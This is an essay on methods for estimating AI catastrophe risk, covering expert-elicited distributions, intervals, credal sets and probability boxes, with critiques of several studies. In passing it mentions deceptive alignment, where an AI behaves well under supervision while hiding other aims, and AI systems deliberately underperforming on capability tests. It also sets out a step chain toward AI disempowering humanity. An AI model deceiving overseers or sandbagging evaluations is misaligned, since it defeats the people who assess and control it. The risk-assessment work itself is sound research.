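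The SaferAI team's method only partly meets Kaplan and Garrick's standard. Kaplan and Garrick wanted a family of risk curves and insisted that the risk is the curve, not its mean. The SaferAI team reduces each curve to its mean and then shows how uncertain the experts are about that mean.

### Nine cyber scenarios

In the companion study, the team applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state hackers. For each, they estimated yearly losses without AI and at two levels of AI capability. The first level matches the best systems of autumn 2025. The second is that of a hypothetical system that can solve every task in two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench.

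Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each was asked for 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five capability levels, with ranges and reasons, and then for a second round. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, instances of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional profiles. One human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

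In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the interquartile range (the middle half of the distribution). At least three quarters of the probability was therefore on values below the mean. Reporting only the mean would hide that the experts thought the true value was probably lower, while reporting only the interquartile range would leave out the high values that pull the mean up. The simulated experts' totals were lower and less skewed.

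A lognormal shows how much doubt it takes to produce this. With median $m$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for the logarithm, the mean is $m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and the 75th percentile is $m\,e^{0.674\sigma}$. The mean is the larger of the two when

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} > 0.674\,\sigma, \qquad \text{that is, when } \sigma > 1.35$$

For a lognormal with median $m$ and log-scale standard deviation $\sigma$, the 95th percentile is $m\,e^{1.645\sigma}$. When the mean is at the 75th percentile, the 95th percentile is about 9.2 times the median. In the running case the ratio is 10, which is why its mean falls at the 76th percentile. Experts on rare harms can easily be uncertain by a factor of ten, so a mean outside the middle half of the distribution is not unusual. However, the team didn't fit lognormals, and in a mixture of nine experts one or two high estimates could also pull the mean above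 the middle half.

The curves also became flatter and wider in almost every scenario as AI capability rose, and the tails of the human experts' curves grew heavier. This makes sense, because the experts were judging systems that nobody had yet seen. Point estimates for the three capability levels would have shown the change in expected loss but not the growing uncertainty about it.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the average loss was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of the explanation, according to the simulated experts' written reasons, is that AI tools of the time could mislead attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also point to the shape of the distributions. Some of the baseline estimates without AI had wide, lopsided ranges, and the simulated experts often answered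 with narrower, more symmetric ones.

The PERT formula shows how this can reverse a result. A baseline with a minimum of zero, a most likely loss of $1 million and a maximum of $20 million has a mean of $4 million. If AI doubles the most likely loss to $2 million but the fitted maximum is only $8 million, the mean drops to $2.7 million. A headline that AI had cut expected losses by a third would be arithmetically correct but very misleading, and a reader would need both curves to see why.

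The team also measured how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty about total harm, by comparing the distribution of the total before and after fixing that factor. The number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack all contributed to a similar extent, so none stood out as the one to research first.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They recommend the results only for relative judgments, such as which risks to tackle first. That is sensible for a method this new, but it slightly weakens the case for reporting a full distribution, since someone who only wants a ranking could manage with much less.

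### An interval three points wide

A June 2026 preprint on the loss of human control over advanced AI reports a much narrower distribution. It uses a bowtie diagram, with the feared event at the knot, the threats that could cause it on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Barriers on the left may stop a threat from causing the event, and those on the right may prevent a consequence if the event occurs.

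The model has six threats. For each one, the authors multiply the threat's probability by the chance that every barrier against it fails, and then they add up the six results. One threat is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well under supervision and hides other aims. Its most likely probability is 20%, and its three barriers fail with probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%, so it contributes

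$$0.20 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.45 = 2.7\%$$

Every input has a triangular distribution, which rises and falls in straight lines from the lowest value to a peak at the most likely one and down to the highest. For the probability of deceptive alignment, these values are 15%, 20% and 30%. After 1,000 Monte Carlo runs, the median probability of losing control by 2070 was 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

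That interval is about three percentage points wide, for an unprecedented event that could be decades away. The paper takes the narrowness as a sign that the model is consistent and robust, but much of it comes from drawing the 23 inputs independently. In nearly every run, some inputs come out high and others low, and they largely cancel. The paper's sensitivity test instead moves all six threats together, which gives about 8.2% at their lowest values and about 17.9% at their highest, both well outside the 90% interval. If the barriers also go to the ends of their ranges, the formula gives about 4% and 30%.

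The input ranges are themselves uncertain. According to an appendix, many of them were inferred from the paper's sources because no direct quote for the figure was found. The paper's "roughly 1 in 8" would serve a reader better than an interval that nearly excludes 9% and 18%, because here the distribution creates more false precision than the single number.

### Objections to the curve

One objection to the SaferAI method is that it fits a beta curve, which has two adjustable parameters, to three values supplied by the expert. In the team's baseline for the step at which the attacker's code runs on the victim's machines, those values are a 5th percentile of 20%, a peak at 50% and a 95th percentile of 90%. No beta curve matches all three. A beta curve that peaks at 50% is symmetric, so if its 5th percentile is 20%, its 95th must be 80%. A curve that matches both percentiles peaks at about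 63%. The fitted curve is therefore a compromise that reflects the choice of the beta family as well as the estimate.

Murray and colleagues defend the beta distribution because it is flexible and cannot produce impossible values, and they say that using one family throughout keeps the method simple. They list other families as options for later versions. Their defence mostly holds for probabilities, since the two candidate curves have means of 50% and 57%, a small difference compared with a range of 20% to 90%.

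It is less convincing for quantities, because a PERT curve gives no probability to values above its maximum. Even in its most lopsided form, with the peak at the minimum, its 95th percentile is 45% of the way from the minimum to the maximum, so the maximum can never be more than about 2.2 times the 95th percentile. If the fitted curve gives a 5% chance that the average damage per attack is above $10 million, it must give no chance that the average is above about $22 million. A lognormal as wide as the running case, with the same 95th percentile, would put 1.3% of its probability above $22 million, and this 1.3% would account for about a fifth of the mean.

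Murray and colleagues concede that their approach probably understates the total risk where tails are fat, because they ask experts for their uncertainty about an average, and the experts have to allow for extreme events intuitively. They propose modeling the tails separately but haven't yet done so.

A deeper objection is that the curve covers only doubt about the model's inputs and assumes the model itself is right. An attacker might succeed by a route that isn't in the model. Modellers can allow for this with a "leak" term, a probability for all the causes they have left out, but the SaferAI team set it to zero for simplicity. Tests might also miss some of an AI system's abilities, because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed. The published distribution leaves out this possibility, although Murray and colleagues expect that a term for it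 would outweigh every other parameter in the model.

The bowtie preprint contains a plainer example. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, with a 90% interval of 1.75 to 1.96, and describes this as the severity if humans lose control. But its formula multiplies every consequence by the probability of losing control, so the figure also averages over the futures in which nothing goes wrong. Dividing by that probability, 12.8%, gives about 14, which is above the scale's maximum of 10. More Monte Carlo runs would not have revealed the problem, because every run uses the same formula.

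Kaplan and Garrick faced a similar complaint about reactor studies, that the dangerous scenarios are the ones nobody has thought of. They proposed adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability, as with the listed scenarios. There is always some evidence for estimating that probability, since no scenario in the category has happened yet. They also pointed out that every alternative to building reactors has unlisted scenarios too. Similarly, a point estimate leaves out the same scenarios as a distribution from the same model, so the omissions are no reason to prefer the point estimate. But readers may think an interval covers all of the analysts' doubt, which a point estimate doesn't suggest.

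### Several models at once

The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on for their list of open problems nearly agreed on another response, which is to build several models of the same risk with different assumptions. Confidence should rise if the models give similar answers, and if they don't, the differences show which assumptions matter most. Models that give very different estimates of yearly damage can still produce the same ranking of possible safeguards, and for many decisions the ranking matters more than the estimates.

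For the bowtie result, a second model in which the threats rise and fall together would have given a much wider interval, and readers would have seen that the original interval was narrow mostly because of the independence assumption. Using several models helps less with blind spots they share. Teams that rely on the same few experts and benchmarks can easily agree on a wrong answer.

To get back to a single distribution, modellers have to average the results. Jackson and colleagues suggest Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it has predicted. They cite its success in weather forecasting, where forecasters can check their predictions every day. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record, so modellers would have to set the weights by judgment too.

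The choice of weights can affect the average more than anything inside the models. Suppose three models put the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. With equal weights the average is 3.7 in 10,000, and 90% of it comes from the most pessimistic model. If that model's weight drops to 10% and the other two share the rest equally, the average falls to 1.5 in 10,000. Modellers who can't defend one set of weights over another could report the three results side by side, but those results wouldn't be a single distribution.

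## The case for intervals and imprecise probabilities

When several models of the same risk disagree and nobody can defend one set of weights for averaging them, supporters of imprecise probability would report all the results, or their range, until more evidence arrives.

### Too little evidence for one distribution

Suppose you have watched a coin land a hundred times, about half of them heads, so you put the probability of heads on the next toss at 50%. You might also say 50% for an unfamiliar coin that may be biased in either direction, because you have no reason to favour heads or tails. The first estimate has more evidence behind it, which John Maynard Keynes called "weight". In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the probability of heads is {0.5} for the first coin and [0, 1], the whole range from impossible to certain, for the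 second.

Second-order distributions can also represent the difference between the coins, with a narrow distribution for the first and a wide one for the second. If you start from a flat distribution over all possible biases, a single head moves your estimate for the stranger's coin from 50% to 67%. After a hundred tosses split evenly, one more head moves it only to 50.5%.

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley, who developed the main theories of imprecise probability, object that without data on the stranger's coin, you have no grounds for a flat curve over its bias or for any other curve. Walley thinks that when there is little or no information, even the most careful reasoning can't be expected to show that one opinion is the only reasonable one.

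Levi distinguishes this from a more ordinary kind of vagueness, in which an expert has a definite probability in mind but can't state it exactly, and better questions would narrow her range to a point. In the cases that interest Levi, the range would remain however well she was questioned, even if she knew her own mind perfectly, because her evidence doesn't favour any value within it. A reported range of "10% to 40%" could be of either kind.

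Levi also thought that a set of probabilities represents a divided panel better than an average does. Suppose one expert gives each of two safeguards a one in three chance of failing, another gives each a two in three chance, and both consider the failures independent. If you average their opinions, each safeguard fails with probability 50%, but both fail with probability 28%, not 25%. The average contains a link between the safeguards that neither expert believes in. (Someone unsure which expert is right would want that link, since one failure is evidence for the pessimist. But the panel did not agree on it.)

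### Buying and selling prices

Walley defines lower and upper probabilities by prices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the next order gets past a laboratory supplier's screening and nothing otherwise, and you value every dollar equally. Your lower probability that the order gets through is the highest price at which you would buy the ticket, and your upper probability is the lowest price at which you would sell it, both as shares of $100. Someone with a single probability of 25% buys below $25 and sells above it, so their lower and upper probabilities are both 25%.

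For a credal set $\mathcal{C}$ and an event $E$, the prices are the lowest and highest probabilities in the set:

$$\underline{P}(E) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{C}} p(E), \qquad \overline{P}(E) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{C}} p(E) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } E)$$

Panel B, from the first section, has several unranked models whose probabilities that the order gets through range from 10% to 40%. It buys the ticket for $10 or less, which is a fair price or better under every model, and sells it for $40 or more. At $25 it does neither, and it would still do neither at $24. An indifferent buyer would accept the ticket if the price dropped by a cent, so Panel B isn't indifferent.

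Another ticket pays $100 if the supplier stops the order. Panel B puts the chance of that between 60% and 90%, so it will pay up to $60. Its maximum prices for the two tickets add up to $70, although the tickets together are certain to pay $100. The $30 difference corresponds to the interval's width of 30 percentage points.

Panel A has a second-order distribution with the same printed range and a mean of 23%. It would pay $23 for the first ticket and $77 for the second, a total of $100, just as it would if it had a single probability of 23%.

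Many people bet like Panel B in a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. No single probability for blue fits both choices. A second-order distribution doesn't fit them either, because only its mean affects the bets. If the probability of blue is instead the whole interval from zero to two thirds, both choices make sense as a preference for known odds.

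That doesn't prove the preference is wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Al-Najjar and Weinstein's rival explanation that people suspect whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds. It also cites experiments in which the pattern was less common than its fame would suggest.

### What a flat curve adds

An analyst who has only a range but needs a distribution may well spread the probability evenly across the range. For Panel B, this would give a mean of 25% and a one in three chance that the rate is below 20%, neither of which the panel claimed.

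The result also depends on which quantity the analyst spreads the probability over. The philosopher Jake Chandler points out that spreading probability evenly over a quantity spreads it unevenly over its inverse, even though both describe the same thing. The encyclopedia's real-world example is ice in clouds, which a climate modeller can describe by how fast it falls or how long it stays up.

Suppose we knew only the range in the running case, from 6 in a million to 6 in 10,000 a year. Three analysts could each spread the probability evenly over that range and get very different answers.

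| Spread evenly over | Mean yearly probability | Chance that the risk is above 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The yearly probability | 3.0 in 10,000 | 84% |
| Its logarithm | 1.3 in 10,000 | 39% |
| The average wait for a catastrophe (about 1,700 to 167,000 years) | 2.8 in 100,000 | 5% |

Each analyst could say they had assumed nothing beyond the range, yet their means differ by a factor of 11. The set of all distributions on the range avoids this problem because it is the same set on every scale.

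The best reply is to choose the scale for a reason. Jon Williamson, who defends a rule for picking the least committal single distribution, accepts that the answer depends on the language used to describe the problem, but argues that the choice of language reflects part of your evidence. Experts who think about rare risks in powers of ten have some reason to use a logarithmic scale. The panel in the running case also gave a median, so it provided more information than two end points. The argument against flat curves is strongest when experts will commit only to a range.

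### Tipping points in the climate

Between October 2005 and April 2006, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues elicited lower and upper probabilities from climate scientists for large changes that global warming might trigger (*Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, 2009). They analysed five changes in detail: a near shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions. As with AI catastrophes, the experts had few data and no reliable models.

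Of the 52 experts who took part, 43 gave probabilities and nine declined to give any. They worked through an interactive computer questionnaire and chose which events to comment on. For each event and each of three warming scenarios running to 2200, an expert went through these steps:

1. Say whether it is more likely that warming will trigger the event or that it won't.
2. Reject any verbal labels, from a list based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, that don't fit your beliefs.
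3. Give conservative lower and upper bounds on the probability.

The software checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results. The experts ruled out probabilities that did not fit their beliefs, whereas in the usual procedure, experts look for the one that fits best.

A third of the intervals covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 100%. Some of that width may reflect the range of temperatures within each scenario, not ignorance about the climate system. The lower bound was zero in 71% of the answers for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high. The team saw this as an advantage, because an expert could express concern about an event with a high upper bound and doubt with a lower bound of zero. That should reduce the bias that comes from asking people about a dramatic event. It doesn't correct for self-selection, and the most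 worried scientists may have been the most willing to take part.

The team then calculated bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events, using the answers of the best-qualified experts on each event. In one version, every expert had equal weight. In the other, each expert's weight could range from zero to twice the equal share, and the team chose the weights that gave the lowest lower bound.

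| Warming since 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, weights free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4 °C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

The upper bound was 100% in every case except low warming with equal weights, where it was 86%.

Kriegler and colleagues concluded from the lower bounds alone that their experts' answers did not support economists' treatment of climate catastrophes as severe but unlikely. One economic assessment had put the chance of losing a quarter of world output at 1.2% for 2.5 °C of warming and 6.8% for 6 °C. Kriegler and colleagues admit that the comparison is loose, because nobody knew how much economic damage the tipping points would do. But a critic couldn't dismiss the 16% lower bound as a made-up best guess, since the experts had been free to answer zero.

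The upper bounds were 100%, so the study could not have shown that any amount of warming was safe. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a developer who wants to show that a model's risk is below a tolerance needs an upper bound below that tolerance.

### Bands and missing scenarios

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) already use a simpler relative of the interval for AI. They have assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands instead of giving an exact probability. They argue that bands make estimates for unprecedented events more manageable and reduce false precision. Eight of the bands each span a factor of ten, from "1 in 10 to 1 in 1" down to "1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million". The ninth starts at 1 in a trillion, so no band covers probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

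A table fixes the edges of these bands, and their width doesn't depend on how much the assessor knows, so they are not credal intervals. The range in the running case overlaps three bands, so an assessor who picked one would be claiming more knowledge than the panel had. When team members still disagree after discussion, they keep the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk, so the result is closer to an upper probability than to a range.

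The workbook then combines the likelihood band with one of six severity levels to give a risk level from 0 to 9. At the worst severity level, which starts at 500 million deaths, risk level 8 covers every probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Reporting only the "8" avoids false precision but also hides this range from the reader.

Some of the everyday examples meant to help assessors choose a band are also wrong, so an assessor who trusted them would choose the wrong band. The example for "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100" is rolling two sixes three times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 46,656. A straight flush in poker is listed in a more likely band than four of a kind, although four of a kind is more than 15 times as likely.

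Murray and colleagues use Bayesian networks, which attach ordinary probabilities to linked events, instead of imprecise methods, partly because the computation for imprecise methods can be demanding. This objection is weak for their basic three-part formula. Raising any factor raises the result, so one calculation with every low end and another with every high end give the bounds. The objection is stronger when a single cause, such as the attacker's skill, affects several parts of the model in different directions, because software then has to search for the combination that gives the most extreme result.

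Harms that nobody has thought of are a problem for every reporting format. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the central difficulty with frontier AI is listing the events to assign probabilities to. Their model is US terrorism insurance, where a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. For AI, they propose repeated rounds in which one group writes similarly detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate the probabilities and losses. Each round would identify some events that nobody had imagined before. The intended output is still a set of ordinary probability distributions over outcomes, not a credal interval.

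Their argument affects an interval's lower and upper bounds differently. Adding a missing scenario can only raise the total probability of a catastrophe, so a sound lower bound for the listed scenarios is also a lower bound for the total, but an upper bound for the listed scenarios may be too low for the total. If the list is incomplete, modellers may be able to defend only a lower bound, such as "at least 1 in 100,000 a year".

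Some work from 2026 does apply credal sets to AI, but for other purposes. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator who can test AI systems only from the outside and wants to design licences that attract compliant providers and deter the rest. They prove that this is possible only if the test-result distributions that break the rule form a credal set, so that any random mixture of two failing systems also fails. A rule that requires 65% accuracy for each of two groups of users does not meet this condition. If one system scores 90% and 50%, and another 50% and 90%, both fail, but a provider who sends each query to one of them at random scores 70% for both groups and passes.

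Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build classifiers that produce a credal set (a set of probability distributions) for each case and guard against the worst distributions in it. An explicit formula shrinks the set as the number of similar training examples grows. Experts who estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe have no similar examples to count, so they must also judge how wide to make their interval.

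### Elga's two bets

Panel B's caution can cost it money. If it is offered the ticket that pays $100 if the order gets through, for $30, it may refuse, because it values the ticket at between $10 and $40. It may also refuse to pay $65 for the opposite ticket, which pays $100 if the order doesn't get through and which it values at between $60 and $90. But the two tickets together cost $95 and always pay $100, so a panel that refuses both has turned down a certain profit of $5.

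Nobody with a single probability would turn down both tickets. If you think the first is overpriced at $30, you give the order less than a 30% chance of getting through, so the second is worth more than $70 to you and you buy it.

In 2010, Adam Elga used two bets on a coin of unknown bias to argue that rational people must have sharp probabilities. He claimed that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler and, separately, Sahlin and Weirich pointed out a kind of rule that does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele object that this kind of rule gives strange results in other problems, and they defend rules that permit refusing both bets without requiring it. The encyclopedia adds that even if every decision rule failed, imprecise probabilities could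 still correctly describe what someone believes.

These replies leave a practical problem for whoever has to act on a published range. A ministry that judges proposals separately might reject a stockpile that pays off only if there is an attack, and later reject an investment that pays off only if there isn't, even though the two together would have been profitable either way. It would have accepted both if it had seen them together. The ministry needs a rule for deciding with a range, and the experts' report won't include one.

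### Dilation

More evidence can make an interval wider. Suppose a panel puts the probability that an AI model has some dangerous skill at exactly 50%, and then runs a test. The panel knows only that the test gives the right answer between 40% and 90% of the time, whether or not the model has the skill. If the true accuracy is $r$ and the result is positive, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{skill} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.5\,r}{0.5\,r + 0.5\,(1-r)} = r$$

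A positive result therefore turns 50% into "40% to 90%", and a negative one turns it into "10% to 60%". Philosophers call this widening dilation. In Roger White's more extreme example, you know nothing about whether a proposition is true. Someone paints a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the proposition on one side and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. Once the coin is tossed and you see which sentence landed face up, your probability of heads widens from exactly 50% to the whole range from 0 to 100%.

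White argues that this is irrational because, if you know your probability will be 0 to 100% whatever you see, it should already be 0 to 100% before the toss.

Defenders reply that every member of the credal set updates correctly. People with definite but different views of the test's accuracy can all say 50% before the test and disagree after it without any of them making a mistake. In White's coin example, the two possible outcomes give the same interval but different credal sets. A member who was confident in the proposition becomes confident of heads if the coin lands with the proposition face up, and confident of tails if it lands with the denial face up.

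I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly speaking, someone with precise probabilities can expect to benefit from new information. Dilation undermines this result, and Bradley and Steele have recovered only part of it. Dilation also makes an interval's width a poor measure of how much evidence there is. An interval can be wide after an informative test, or after two reliable witnesses contradict each other. A panel with a second-order distribution over the test's accuracy, with a mean of 65%, would avoid this problem and report 65% after a positive result and 35% after a negative one.

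### Inertia

An interval from 0 to 100% never narrows. Let $p_1$ be the probability of some evidence $E$ if a hypothesis $H$ is true, and $p_2$ its probability if $H$ is false. Each member of the credal set updates by

$$p(H \mid E) = \frac{p_1\,p(H)}{p_1\,p(H) + p_2\,(1 - p(H))}$$

If a panel expresses complete ignorance about $H$ as the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1, updating on evidence leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The probabilities in between move but still fill the whole range, so the panel could never learn anything about $H$.

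Walley was untroubled by this because he regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state of little practical use. He pointed out that near-complete ignorance can still lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, suppose the interval for $H$ runs from 1% to 99%, and each piece of evidence is 100 times as likely if $H$ is true as if it is false. The first piece raises the lower end to 50%, and the second raises it to 99%. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the full interval is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would change the updating rule to drop any member of the set that gave the observed evidence a very low probability.

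Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that belief inertia is quite a general problem, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it does not arise for a large class of imprecise beliefs. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the dilemma for people who adopted intervals so that their beliefs would reflect only their evidence. They can't learn if they keep the full interval, but trimming it seems to go beyond the evidence.

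A less extreme version affects real elicitations. If we took the zeros in the climate study literally, no later observation except the event itself could raise those lower bounds by Bayes' rule. Experts who answer "zero" to be cautious should know this, and a questionnaire could instead ask for the smallest probability they would take seriously.

### Sharp end points

The 1% in the example above was arbitrary. With a lower end of 1 in a million, reaching 99% would have taken four pieces of evidence instead of two. Supporters of intervals ask why an expert should say 75% and not 75.01%, and the same question applies to both ends of an interval.

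Walley answers that a credal set usually describes only part of what a person believes. On that reading, a lower probability of 10% means that the panel is willing to buy the ticket at $10, but not that it would refuse at $10.01, so the end point needn't mark an exact boundary in anyone's mind. Lyon (2017) treats imprecise probabilities as part of a model of vague belief, which similarly suggests that the model has exact end points even though the belief doesn't.

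Both answers work better for describing someone's state of mind than for a number that others will use. The climate team's lower bound for medium warming was 36% with equal weights and 16% when each weight could vary by up to 100%. The evidence didn't single out 100% as the right allowance, and a smaller one could have put the bound anywhere between 16% and 36%. The full paper reports the bounds for both cases, so its readers can see how far the end point moves, but the abstract gives only the 16%.

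## What each format does to a chain of uncertain steps

The ends of a range matter more when analysts multiply several ranges. Suppose an attacker has to get into a company's network, run code there and gain administrator rights. A panel puts each step's probability of success between 10% and 50%, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is the product of the three probabilities.

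| How the panel reports each step | Result for the whole attempt |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of 30% | 2.7% |
| Interval from 10% to 50% | 0.1% to 12.5% |
| Distribution, with independent errors | Mean 2.7%, 90% range 0.6% to 6.7% |
| Distribution, with fully correlated errors | Mean 3.9%, 90% range 0.2% to 11% |

Both distributions treat every value between 10% and 50% as equally likely.

### Where the differences come from

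An analyst multiplies the low ends of the three ranges to get the bottom of the interval, and the high ends to get the top. This requires no assumption about how the panel's errors are related. If each true probability lies inside its range, the product must lie between 0.1% and 12.5%. But the interval widens quickly as steps are added. Its top is five times its bottom for one step, 125 times for three and more than 15,000 times for six.

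If the errors are independent, a Monte Carlo simulation draws each step's probability separately. The mean is exactly 2.7%, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. As in the bowtie model, high and low draws largely cancel out, so the simulated range is much narrower than the interval. Only one run in a thousand has all three values in the top tenth of their ranges. On a logarithmic scale, the simulated spread grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while the interval's width grows in proportion to the number of steps. With six steps, the 95th percentile would be only about 34 times the 5th.

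With fully correlated errors, the simulation draws one value and uses it for all three steps, so one run in ten has all three values in the top tenth of their distribution. The 5th percentile of each input is 12% and the 95th is 48%. Cubing these gives 0.2% and 11% as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the product.

The correlation also raises the mean. If $p$ is the shared value, with mean $\mu = 0.3$ and variance $\sigma^2 = 0.4^2/12 = 0.0133$, then for a symmetric distribution

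$$E[p^3] = \mu^3 + 3\mu\sigma^2 = 0.027 + 0.012 = 0.039$$

Three steps at 30% give 2.7%. Three steps at 50% give 12.5%, which is 9.8 percentage points higher, while three steps at 10% give 0.1%, which is 2.6 points lower. The high runs therefore raise the average more than the low runs reduce it.

The single number depends on how the panel's errors are correlated across steps. By the total-probability argument, the panel should report the mean of its beliefs about the whole attempt, which is 2.7% if the errors are independent and 3.9% if they are fully correlated. A panel that multiplies its midpoints has assumed independence, perhaps without noticing. Only the interval requires no assumption about the correlation.

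### Why conditional probabilities don't solve this

Conditional probabilities account for links between the steps, such as an attacker's skill helping at every stage. But the expert may also be wrong about something that affects every estimate, such as how much an AI model helps. If the model helps more than the expert thinks, all three estimates will be too low.

Jackson and colleagues expect this kind of correlation in AI risk models, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware evade detection. They report that most current risk models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent, which they consider rarely justified.

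In principle, a panel can include the correlation in its single numbers. Suppose it knows that the three steps have the same success rate but thinks this rate could be anything from 10% to 50%. Its probability for the first step is 30%. Success at the first step is some evidence of a high rate, so its probability for the second step should then be 34%, and after two successes its probability for the third should be 38%. The three probabilities multiply to 3.9%. But an expert asked for the rate at which attackers get past each step will probably give 10% to 50% three times, and the midpoints multiply to 2.7%.

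SaferAI's simulation keeps each expert's answers together, which preserves the correlation that arises when some experts are more pessimistic than others. The errors within one expert's answers can still be correlated, and modelling this takes more judgments. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45. The correlations are also uncertain, sometimes too uncertain to be worth adding. They see this as a practical reason to use models with few parameters.

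### Probability boxes

An analyst who knows more than the end points but doesn't want to assume independence can use a probability box, which is a pair of bounds on a whole distribution. For every value, the box gives the lowest and highest probability that the true rate is at or below that value. On a graph, the bounds are two rising curves, and any distribution whose curve stays between them is compatible with the box. If the bounds coincide, the box is an ordinary distribution. If the analyst knows only the end points, the bounds are as far apart as the range allows.

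The next table shows how much each extra assumption narrows the result in the three-step example. The middle column gives the panel's probability that the attempt succeeds, and the last column gives the chance that the true success rate is above 10%.

| What the analyst assumes | Probability of success | Chance that the true rate is above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ranges | 0.1% to 12.5% | 0% to 100% |
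| A median of 30% for each step | 0.6% to 7.6% | 0% to 50% |
| All values equally likely for each step | 2.1% to 3.9% | 0% to 18% |
| The same, with fully correlated errors | 3.9% | 9% |
| The same, with independent errors | 2.7% | 0.3% |

In the last two rows, the chance of a rate above 10% differs by a factor of 30 depending on whether the analyst assumes independence or full correlation. The panel did not tell the analyst which to assume. The second and third rows assume neither, but still use what the panel said about each step.

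In the second row, a median of 30% means that each step has at most a 50% chance of being above 30%. For the product to exceed 10%, every step has to be above 40%, so the chance of this is at most 50%. It reaches 50% if all three steps are at 50% together half of the time. If the analyst could justify assuming that the steps are independent, but not the shape of their distributions, the limit would fall to one half cubed, or 12.5%.

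The 18% in the third row is twice the figure for full correlation. Under full correlation, three steps at 44% give a product of 8.5%, which falls short of 10%. In the worst case, the three rates fall between 43% and 50% at the same times, but higher rates for some steps offset a lower rate for another, so the product always just reaches 10%. Running the simulation once with independent errors and once with fully correlated errors would miss this case.

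Probability boxes have several drawbacks. The bounds at different values can come from different arrangements of the errors, so the more pessimistic curve isn't a forecast that anyone has to believe. For example, the arrangement that gives 18% at the 10% mark isn't the worst one at other marks. As with plain intervals, the calculation gets harder when one factor affects several terms, and harder still in long chains. If the analyst knows very little, the box reflects that accurately but isn't very useful.

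### Applying a Fermi-paradox method to AI risk

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) produced one of the lower published estimates of AI risk, using independent sampling and a disputed choice of average. It applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when plausible estimates imply that there should be many. Researchers get those estimates by multiplying several very uncertain factors. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord picked one published estimate at random for each factor, multiplied them and repeated this many times. They found that a large average number of civilisations is compatible with a good chance that there are none besides ours.

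Bates, a health economist, entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation that wanted to test its views on AI. The foundation put the risk of catastrophe, given the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), at 15%, and said an estimate of 3% would greatly change its plans. Bates adapted the chain that Carlsmith had used to reach 5%, dropping the step in which the technology is invented and adding one to exclude deliberate misuse. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step.

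| Step, given the ones before it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are at first much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It encounters inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
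| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

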